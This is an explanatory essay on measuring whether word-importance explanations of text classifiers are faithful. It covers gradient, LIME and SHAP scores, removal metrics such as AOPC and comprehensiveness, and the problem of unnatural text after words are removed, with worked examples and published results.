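# Using adversarial perturbation to measure whether text-classifier explanations are faithful

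## Word-importance explanations and what makes them faithful

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most recent classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters alone why a particular review was classified as positive. A word-importance explanation partly answers this question for one prediction by scoring how much each word in the text influenced the result. Several methods produce these scores, and their results often conflict, so researchers want to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier did. One family of tests changes the words that an explanation ranks highest and records how the classifier's confidence changes.

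The conflict shows up even on very short texts. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, ran a sentiment classifier on the review "Great movie for a great nap!" The classifier, built on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa, put the probability of "positive" at 92%, "neutral" at 6% and "negative" at 1%. Most people would read the sentence as a joke at the film's expense, so this looks like a mistake, and a developer would want to know which words caused it. Three standard explanation methods gave these scores for the positive class:

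| Word | SHAP | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | 0.12 | -0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | 0.17 | -0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.04 | -0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.14 | -0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

SHAP ranks the two "great"s highest and gives "nap" no weight, while the gradient method ranks "nap" first. LIME even counts the second "great" against the positive class. SHAP's list is the easiest to believe, because "great" appears twice and the classifier missed the joke. But the classifier may have responded to "nap" in a way no human reader would guess, so we need another way to tell which list is right.

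Disagreement on this scale is common. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared the rankings that different methods produced for 500 test texts per dataset. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones. When DistilBERT, a small language model, classified single sentences from film reviews, tau was only 0.29 between LIME and a method called Integrated Gradients, and 0.06 between LIME and DeepLIFT, a relative of Integrated Gradients. Agreement was substantially higher for an older kind of network, so it depends on the classifier as well as on the methods.

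### From words to a prediction

A classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of longer words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. With 100 numbers per embedding, a review of 19 tokens becomes 1,900 numbers, or one point in a space of 1,900 dimensions. The network uses these numbers to compute a probability for each class. The probabilities add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

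The decision boundary is the set of points in this space where the top two classes tie. Moving a text's embeddings across the boundary flips the prediction. Because the vocabulary is finite, real texts occupy only scattered points, but the network can also compute an output for any point in between. Several explanation methods and some of the tests depend on those in-between points.

### How explanation methods score a word

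The simplest method scores token $i$ by its gradient norm, $\|\partial p/\partial e_i\|$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class and $e_i$ is the token's embedding. This is the length of the gradient vector, whose entries give the rate at which $p$ changes as each number in the embedding changes. The idea comes from image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) interpreted a large gradient as marking a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot.

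Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied gradients to text and found a case where they clearly failed. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had high gradients only in the second clause. Yet it correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as positive, so it must have used the first clause.

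Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, $(\partial p/\partial e_i)\cdot e_i$. This estimates how far $p$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

It often doesn't. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $e'$ to the actual input:

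$$\text{score}_i = (e_i - e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline is usually a set of all-zero embeddings. The scores add up to the difference between $p$ at the input and $p$ at the baseline.

Leave-one-out occlusion needs no gradients. It deletes or blanks one word at a time and uses the resulting fall in $p$ as that word's score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the approach by covering parts of images. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased words from film reviews in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), and some of the scores were negative. For example, erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the network's prediction.

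*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes many random combinations of words from a text and runs the classifier on each altered copy. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts $p$ from which words are present, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score.

SHAP starts from an empty text, adds the words one at a time in some order, and credits each word with the resulting change in the classifier's output. A word's score is its average credit over all possible orders. Seven words can be added in 5,040 orders, so practical versions approximate the average. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that a regression like LIME's yields the same scores if it weights the damaged copies in one particular way.

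### Signed and unsigned scores

The gradient norm is unsigned, so it gives only the size of a word's influence. The other five methods, as described above, are signed. A positive score means the word supports the predicted class, and a negative score means it counts against that class.

Some methods can produce either kind of score. Gradients and Integrated Gradients both start with one number per embedding dimension, and the user has to choose how to combine these into one number per word. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses two versions of each method, one that takes the mean, which keeps the sign, and one that takes the length of the vector, which discards it.

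The choice between a signed and an unsigned method can decide how well an explanation does on a test. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, discuss a sentence that contains the word "hate" but that the classifier labels positive. A signed method should rank "hate" near the bottom, because it is evidence against the prediction. An unsigned method can rank it near the top, because the output may respond strongly to a change in that word. Deleting "hate" would do little to the classifier's confidence in "positive", but replacing it with a still more negative verb might flip the prediction. The signed ranking therefore does better here on a test that deletes words, and the unsigned one on a test that looks for damaging changes, though neither is necessarily wrong.

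### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME's explanation for one of them rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. However, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the explanation was probably close to how the classifier actually decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry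 more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge given such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who already understood the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. Asking annotators to mark the important words in advance doesn't help, because they mark the words a sensible reader would use, and a classifier's mistakes need explaining too. Showing that explanations help people do a task isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted content words, and would make better decisions without learning anything about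 how the classifier works.

Neely and colleagues did not accept this. After finding little agreement between methods, they recommended having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand. That is a reasonable way to choose an explanation that users will like, but it fails as a check on faithfulness in the cases that matter. For the "great nap" review, it would favour SHAP's list whether or not that list is accurate.

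Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is normally no ground truth. A linear classifier's weights show how important each word is, but there is no agreed way to reduce a deep network's many arithmetic operations to one true importance score per word. Comparing a new method with an established one does not solve this because, as Neely and colleagues point out, no established method has proved fit to be the standard. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that none of the experimental checks they considered could establish whether a bad result was caused by unnatural test inputs, a faulty model or a faulty explanation method. They instead derived Integrated Gradients from axioms stating properties that any good method should have.

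Axioms rule out some explanations but don't determine a single one. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, evaluated at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions and that asking which of two explanations is "correct" is usually ill-posed.

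That conclusion seems right about the mathematics, but it doesn't help the developer with the "great nap" review. A developer who reads that "nap" is the most important word will expect the output to depend on "nap" more than on "for", and can test this by changing the words and running the classifier again. The result will be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They suggest asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

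### Adversarial examples for text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within set limits, so that the model's prediction changes. An attacker can change every pixel in an image by an amount too small to see. Words can't be changed that gradually, because there is nothing halfway between "nap" and "sleep". Attacks on text classifiers work around this limit in two main ways.

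An attacker with access to gradients can change the embeddings instead of the words. The standard technique, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at the real embeddings and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers $p$ fastest. If a step leaves a permitted neighbourhood around the start, the algorithm moves the point back inside. The end point usually doesn't correspond to any real word, but we can measure its distance from the original. This lets us estimate the minimum adversarial perturbation, which is the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction when only chosen words may change.

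An attacker without access to gradients can still swap words for synonyms, watch the output probabilities and keep the swaps that weaken the prediction most. The resulting text is readable, but its quality depends on the list of synonyms. For a different test, Yin and colleagues made near-copies of texts using a list of words with similar embeddings, filtered to remove opposites. The swaps still turned "world oil market" into "planet oil trade" and, in another article, "billion" into "trillion".

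Li, Monroe and Jurafsky raised an early doubt about this approach in 2016, writing that adversarial methods are better at exposing a model's flaws than at showing how it reaches decisions. Checking an existing explanation with an attack is a more modest aim than using the attack as the explanation, but their objection still partly applies, because how easily a prediction flips depends on the classifier as well as on the words the explanation picked out.

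### The usual datasets and classifiers

Three datasets recur in this research. The figures below are for the versions Yin and colleagues used, which have two classes each (AG News originally has four topics).

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average length in tokens | BERT accuracy | BiLSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | 19 | 90.7% | 84.2% |
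| Yelp | customer reviews | positive, negative | 120 | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| AG News | news articles | world, business | 36 | 96.9% | 95.9% |

BERT (2018) is a transformer, which updates each token's representation at every layer using a weighted sum over all the tokens in the text. RoBERTa (2019) has nearly the same design but was trained for longer on more text. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that processes the tokens in order, once forwards and once backwards, updating a running summary at each token. All three are small by the standards of 2026, and results for them may not carry over to much larger models.

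## Why perturbing important words should lower confidence, and scores based on removal

If a prediction really depends on the words that an explanation ranks highest, then removing those words should make the classifier less confident. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, give this as the intuition behind comprehensiveness, one of the standard removal-based metrics. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

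1. For a given text, the classifier's output depends on some words more than on others.
2. Changing the words it depends on most changes the output most.
3. A faithful explanation ranks those words highest.

Conclusion: changing an explanation's top-ranked words should cost more confidence than changing the same number of random words.

Premise 1 is safest for sentiment. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, ranked words by leave-one-out occlusion and deleted them from the top until a small neural network changed its prediction. This took about 6% of the words in film reviews, but about 27% in newsgroup posts on Christianity or atheism. Nguyen suggests that a few words such as "terrific" can determine a review's sentiment, while the evidence for a topic is spread over many words. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in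 *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, found similarly that their image explanations beat a random ranking by much less on cluttered scenes, where evidence is almost everywhere. If every word mattered equally, no ranking could beat a random one, so a small advantage over random doesn't by itself show that an explanation is unfaithful.

The comparison with random words is needed because removing almost anything can disturb a classifier. It doesn't fix another weakness, which is that the tests infer faithfulness from a large fall in confidence, when the premises imply only that a faithful explanation will produce one. Someone could get an excellent score by searching for the words whose removal hurts the prediction most, and the resulting list might be accurate only about the effects of removal. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) raises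 a related concern about checks that perturb words one at a time, which are so similar to explanation methods that they may only validate one explanation with another.

### Words that count against the prediction

Changing an influential word doesn't always lower confidence. Nguyen gives the example of a negative film review that calls Steve Martin "one of the funniest men alive" and then describes the reviewer's disappointment. The classifier predicted "positive". The explanation listed "funniest" and "hilarious" as evidence for that prediction and "disappointment" as strong evidence against it. Deleting "disappointment" should therefore raise the classifier's confidence in this wrong prediction.

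Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, tested this with a network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They compared two ways of scoring words, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the squared gradient norm. LRP works backwards through the network, dividing the output score among each layer's neurons according to their contributions, until every word has a positive or negative share. Squared gradient norms are never negative. They took posts that the network had misclassified, scored each word's relevance to the correct topic, and deleted words starting with the lowest-scoring.

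Deleting the words with the most negative LRP scores raised accuracy, so those words had been evidence against the correct class. With gradients, deleting the lowest-scoring words affected accuracy less than deleting random ones. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), a later study by the same group, suggests this is likely because the lowest gradient scores are mostly zeros and tend to belong to words that don't affect the decision.

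Premise 2 should therefore be narrowed to say that removing the words that support the prediction should lower confidence most. An unsigned explanation can do badly on a removal test simply because its top words include some that count against the prediction, as in the "hate" example.

### Words that matter only together

Suppose the classifier in the "great nap" example needs only one "great" to predict "positive". Deleting either "great" would change almost nothing, but deleting both would change a lot. The opposite can happen with a phrase like "not bad", where deleting either word removes the effect of the pair.

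*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small numerical example of an imaginary model with four input features. The model gives the full input a score of 20, and dividing the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities.

| Features removed | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 14 |
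| 3 and 4 | 19 |

Features 3 and 4 can largely replace each other, so removing either one lowers confidence only slightly, but removing both eliminates nearly all of it. An explanation that gives the four features scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predicts the drop from removing each feature alone. However, removing its top two features lowers confidence by only 14 points. A rival explanation with scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3 gets the individual drops wrong, but removing its top two features lowers confidence by 19 points, so it scores higher on a test that removes two features at once.

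Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that either explanation is the unfaithful one. They point out that a list of scores can be read as a prediction of what each change would do, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out a set of features. Premise 3 is incomplete until the tester chooses one of these readings, and removing the top few words together treats the list as a set.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out in 2020 that removal tests assume different parts of the input contribute independently. They called this the linearity assumption and said they did not necessarily endorse it.

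Nguyen's newsgroup results suggest, though only indirectly, that words do not contribute independently in practice. If they did, leave-one-out occlusion should be very hard to beat, because it measures the effect of each single deletion directly. But ranking words by their gradients flipped the neural network's predictions sooner, after 22% of the words were deleted instead of 27%.

One response is to let an explanation score groups of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans. It compares the span pairs with random ones that contain the same number of tokens on average. This matters because removing more text usually lowers the classifier's confidence more, whichever words are removed.

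### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek and colleagues introduced the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) for explanations of image classifiers. They replaced small patches of an image with random pixels, starting with the patch that the explanation ranked highest, and recorded the classifier's output after each step. For text, let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted, and let $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ be the text without its $k$ top-ranked words. Then

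$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(p(x) - p(x_{\setminus 1..k})\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of words to remove. The tester averages this over all the texts in a dataset. The divisor is $L+1$ because the original sum also includes $k=0$, where nothing has changed yet and the fall is zero.

The perturbation curve plots $p$ against the number of words removed. If the influential words go first, $p$ falls early and stays low, which leaves a large area between the curve and its starting level, so a higher AOPC is better.

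In the image experiments, LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, while gradients scored below a random ranking on one of them. Samek and colleagues argue that gradients show what change would make an image look more or less like a car, rather than which parts of it led the classifier to answer "car". They add that the images in that dataset were unlike the classifier's training images, which may make its gradients less meaningful. So an explanation method can draw on real information about the model and still score below a random ranking on this test.

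Nguyen applied AOPC to text, with $L$ set to 10. Arras and colleagues had tracked accuracy, which requires the correct label for every text. Nguyen instead tracked the probability of the predicted class, so the test also works on unlabelled texts. The test can also check the words that a signed explanation marks as opposing the prediction. When the neural network classified film reviews, deleting the words that leave-one-out occlusion marked as supporting the prediction gave an AOPC of 24.4 percentage points. Deleting the words it marked as opposing the prediction gave -7.4 points, meaning that confidence rose.

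### The share of words removed before the label flips

Another score ignores the probabilities and waits for the predicted class to change. For a text of $n$ words, the decision-flip fraction is

$$f(x) = \frac{k^*}{n}$$

where $k^*$ is the smallest number of top-ranked words whose removal changes the predicted class. If the class never changes, $f(x)$ is 1. A lower fraction is better. Chan and colleagues credit this score to Serrano and Smith (2019), but Nguyen had used it a year earlier under the name "switching point".

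Fidelity, as Crothers and colleagues define it, turns the fraction around so that higher is better. Over $N$ texts,

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)$$

A fidelity of 0.7 means that, on average, the label flipped after 30% of the words were removed. A text whose label never flips contributes zero.

Nguyen's results on film reviews show how AOPC and the decision-flip fraction behave for two classifiers. Logistic regression is linear, so leave-one-out occlusion produces its true ranking.

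| Explanation | AOPC, logistic regression | AOPC, neural network | Words deleted before flip, logistic regression | Words deleted before flip, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7 points | 0.8 points | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 31.7 | 21.3 | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 36.9 | 24.3 | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 37.2 | 24.4 | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Gradient | not tested | 24.4 | not tested | 6.4% |

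On logistic regression, the true ranking gets the best result on both scores, and LIME approaches it as the number of samples grows. This is the most direct support for the argument, because the classifier's inner workings are known. But it is also the easiest case, because a linear model adds up its words' contributions independently, so removing the largest contributors first is bound to lower its score fastest. We can't infer from these results whether the argument holds for a network in which words interact.

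The scores also depend on how confident the classifier was originally. For leave-one-out explanations of the neural network, the share of words that had to be removed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the network's confidence in its prediction. Two explanations are therefore best compared on the same predictions.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues designed their two scores for rationales, which are passages picked out as the reason for a prediction. The same formulas work for the relevant set of a word-importance explanation. If $r$ is that set, then

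$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence falls when the top words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the top words remain, and lower is better, even though the name suggests the opposite. A sufficiency of zero means that the top words alone give the same confidence as the whole text.

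Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after the supposedly important words were removed, which is evidence against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more confident when it saw only the top words. LIME had a slightly negative average sufficiency, -0.079, on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. This is less worrying, because some of the discarded words may have counted against the prediction.

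The tester has to decide how many words belong in $r$. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest using the average length of the passages that human annotators marked in the same dataset. They also define a version that avoids a single cut-off by averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{q\in B}\big(p(x) - p(x_{\setminus q\%})\big), \qquad B = \{1, 5, 10, 20, 50\}$$

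Here $x_{\setminus q\%}$ is the text without the top $q$ per cent of its tokens. Sufficiency has a matching formula. Chan and colleagues divide by 5 instead of 6, which makes every value 20% larger. The percentages suit long documents better than short ones. In an SST-2 sentence of 19 tokens, both 1% and 5% come to less than one token, so the result depends on how the software rounds.

The table below gives the averaged scores for two of the seven datasets in *ERASER*. The film reviews average 774 tokens. The e-SNLI dataset contains sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens, and the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier combined BERT with a BiLSTM. Attention scores come from the weights the network uses to combine its tokens.

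| Explanation | Reviews, comprehensiveness | Reviews, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the reviews, all three methods beat random scores by both measures, as the argument predicts. On e-SNLI, attention is slightly better than random on comprehensiveness and clearly worse on sufficiency, so whether an explanation beats chance can depend on the measure. LIME does best in every column, perhaps partly because it is fitted to the effects of deleting words, which is close to what the test measures.

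### A worked example

Crothers and colleagues give a full set of probabilities for a short excerpt from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". Integrated Gradients ranked "beautiful" as the most important word, followed by "images" and "solemn". The researchers then removed words in that order, either by masking, which replaces a word with the classifier's placeholder for unknown words and so keeps the text's length, or by deletion, which takes the word out and closes the gap. The table shows the probability of "positive" in per cent and the fall from the starting value in percentage points.

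| Latest word removed | Masking: positive | Masking: fall | Deletion: positive | Deletion: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | | 99.1 | |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 1.5 | 98.6 | 0.5 |
| images | 96.4 | 2.7 | 96.4 | 2.7 |
| solemn | 71.7 | 27.4 | 88.0 | 11.1 |
| The | 86.0 | 13.1 | 94.2 | 4.9 |
| and | 94.8 | 4.3 | 94.6 | 4.5 |

With five removals, $L$ is 5 and the divisor is 6. Under masking the falls add up to 49.0, so the AOPC is 49.0 / 6, or about 8.2 points. Under deletion they add up to 23.7, so the AOPC is about 4.0 points. Only the meaning of "removed" differs between the two cases, since the classifier, sentence and explanation are the same. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point about SHAP and related methods, where the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice.

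The AOPC also depends on when the test stops. It would have been 1.4 points if the test had ended after two masked words, but masking a third raises it to 7.9.

The "solemn" row gives comprehensiveness for the top half of the words, which is 27.4 points with masking and 11.1 with deletion. The version that averages over five percentages depends on how we round fractions of a word. With masking, it is 5.8 points if we round up and 4.8 if we round down.

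The probability of "positive" never falls below 50%, so the label never flips and the decision-flip fraction is 1. The sentence therefore contributes zero to the average fidelity, the worst possible result, even though changing the three top-ranked words brought confidence to its lowest point. The label also never flipped for about 35% of the SST-2 texts that Crothers and colleagues tested with BERT.

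The drop in each row can depend on which words were already masked. Confidence falls by 24.7 points when "solemn" is masked, but "beautiful" and "images" were already masked by then, so the drop doesn't show that "solemn" should have ranked first. The three words may support one another, as features 3 and 4 did in the constructed example, but we can't tell from a single order of removal. We also can't tell from one ranking whether 8.2 points is a good AOPC. For that we would need the average AOPC for random orders of the same six words.

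The last two rows are also odd, because confidence rises again as "The" and "and" are removed, and the classifier rates the single word "words" about 95% positive. The classifier's output probably means little when so little normal text remains, since "The" is unlikely to have been evidence against the film. This problem affects all removal-based metrics.

### The same scores on large language models

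Researchers still use these scores in 2026, mostly with much larger models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests explanations of language models with up to 32 billion parameters. It sets the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measures the change in the probability of the correct next token. This test is modelled on the two scores from *ERASER*. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC to evaluate a method that scores each word of a prompt by how much that word raised the probability of the model's response.

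*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) defines comprehensiveness and sufficiency differently. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B classify texts and copy out the words that served as evidence. Comprehensiveness is the share of predictions that change when those words are masked, and sufficiency is the share that stay the same when everything else is masked. When Qwen classified Hindi sentence pairs, masking the evidence changed 72% of its predictions if the explanations were in Hindi, but only 46% if they were in English. Sufficiency was 25% with Hindi explanations and 39% with English ones. The evidence given in English was therefore less necessary for the label but more often sufficient on its own, which Banerjee and colleagues interpret as a sign of justification after the fact.

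*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the scores to models that write text instead of choosing a class. It removes part of the prompt, has the model write a new answer, and measures how well that answer still supports the original sentence. A low comprehensiveness is now the good result. Anyone comparing figures across studies has to check which way the scores run:

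| Study | Better comprehensiveness | Better sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | higher | lower |
| Banerjee and colleagues | higher | higher |
| *Sentence-Level Attribution* | lower | higher |

The study of generated text also found a limit on comprehensiveness that applied to every explanation method it tested. A large model can often write a plausible answer from what it learned in training, even after the relevant part of the prompt is removed. This resembles the case of two words that can replace each other, except that the replacement is the model's learned knowledge, which no change to the prompt can remove.

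## The problem of unnatural text after removal, and softer perturbations

In removal-based metrics, a fall in confidence counts as a sign that the removed words mattered, but confidence may also fall because the remaining text is strange. A film review without its adjectives and half its punctuation is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the texts the classifier learned from, and nothing in training determined how the classifier should respond to it. Confidence can also stay high when it should fall, as it did for the single leftover word "words" in the worked example.

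### Confident predictions from one or two words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found many cases of misplaced confidence by removing the least important words instead of the most important. They scored each word by gradient times input, removed the lowest-scoring word, rescored the rest, and repeated this as long as the network's prediction stayed the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter.

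Feng and colleagues tried it on three tasks, using networks that predate BERT. In SQuAD, the network answers a question about a paragraph. In SNLI, it classifies sentence pairs, as in e-SNLI. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. The shortest versions they found averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

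People did much worse on the shortened texts. The last column of this table gives their accuracy after Feng and colleagues applied a remedy described below. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers.

| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Shortened text | Shortened text, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
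| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

The formula for sufficiency would give "did" a score of 0.78 - 0.91 = -0.13, which is better than a perfect zero. This score is right in one sense, since "did" was enough for this network. But the network still had the paragraph as input and may have based its answer on that alone, so we couldn't infer from the score how it used the full question. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where there is no second text in the input.

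They blame overconfidence. Training rewards a network for confident correct answers on normal text but never for uncertainty on nonsense. They therefore trained the networks further, rewarding uncertainty on the shortened texts and correct answers on the normal ones. Accuracy on normal text barely changed, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts instead did not help.

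### What the classifier never learned

The standard complaint about removal tests is that we can't tell whether lost information or unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit this complaint to Hooker and colleagues (2019) and consider it too weak. They argue that, for any one trained classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. A classifier trained on such texts might have reacted differently, but it would be a different classifier.

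Their own argument starts from readers' assumption that importance scores reflect what the classifier learned from its data. Suppose BERT is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a prediction is explained by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The importance of "terrible" is then the classifier's confidence on "terrible" minus its confidence on the mask token. No training example contained the mask token, so the confidence on it depends largely on factors such as the random starting values of the network's parameters. If the confidence on "terrible" is 0.98, and two training runs give the mask token 0.90 and 0.40, the importance of "terrible" is 0.08 in one run and 0.58 in the other. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on this arbitrary confidence.

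I find this version of the objection more useful because it explains what goes wrong even when nobody disputes the cause of the drop. Developers could take the scores at face value if they only wanted to know how the classifier handles masked text, but they usually want to know how it handles real text.

### Choosing what to put in the gap

Some replacements disturb a classifier less than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of SNLI and SST-2, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared five ways of removing them:

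- deleting the token and closing the gap
- substituting the mask token
- setting the embedding to zero
- blocking the network's attention to the token
- averaging the prediction over plausible substitute words

Because the same tokens were missing each time, any difference in accuracy had to come from the method of removal. The mask token and blocked attention did best. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the classifier and dataset. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it sounds like the most natural option.

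The choice of replacement can also favour particular explanation methods. Integrated Gradients usually uses an all-zero baseline, so it measures almost the same thing as a test that substitutes zeros, but something different from a test that deletes words. LIME normally deletes words, so a deletion test favours it instead. Hase and colleagues matched the methods to their test by having LIME block attention and giving Integrated Gradients a baseline of mask tokens. This removes an unfair handicap but makes the test less independent of the explanations it checks.

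### Training classifiers on incomplete text

If the problem is that the classifier has never seen incomplete text, one solution is to train it on some. Hase and colleagues did this with a method they call counterfactual training, which adds to each training batch a second copy of every text, with a random 50% to 95% of the tokens missing and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between replacements for the missing tokens.

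The table compares ordinary BERT classifiers with counterfactually trained ones, with values in percentage points. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the metric.

| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
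|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| SNLI, random search | -1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | -1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| BoolQ, random search | -0.6 | -2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

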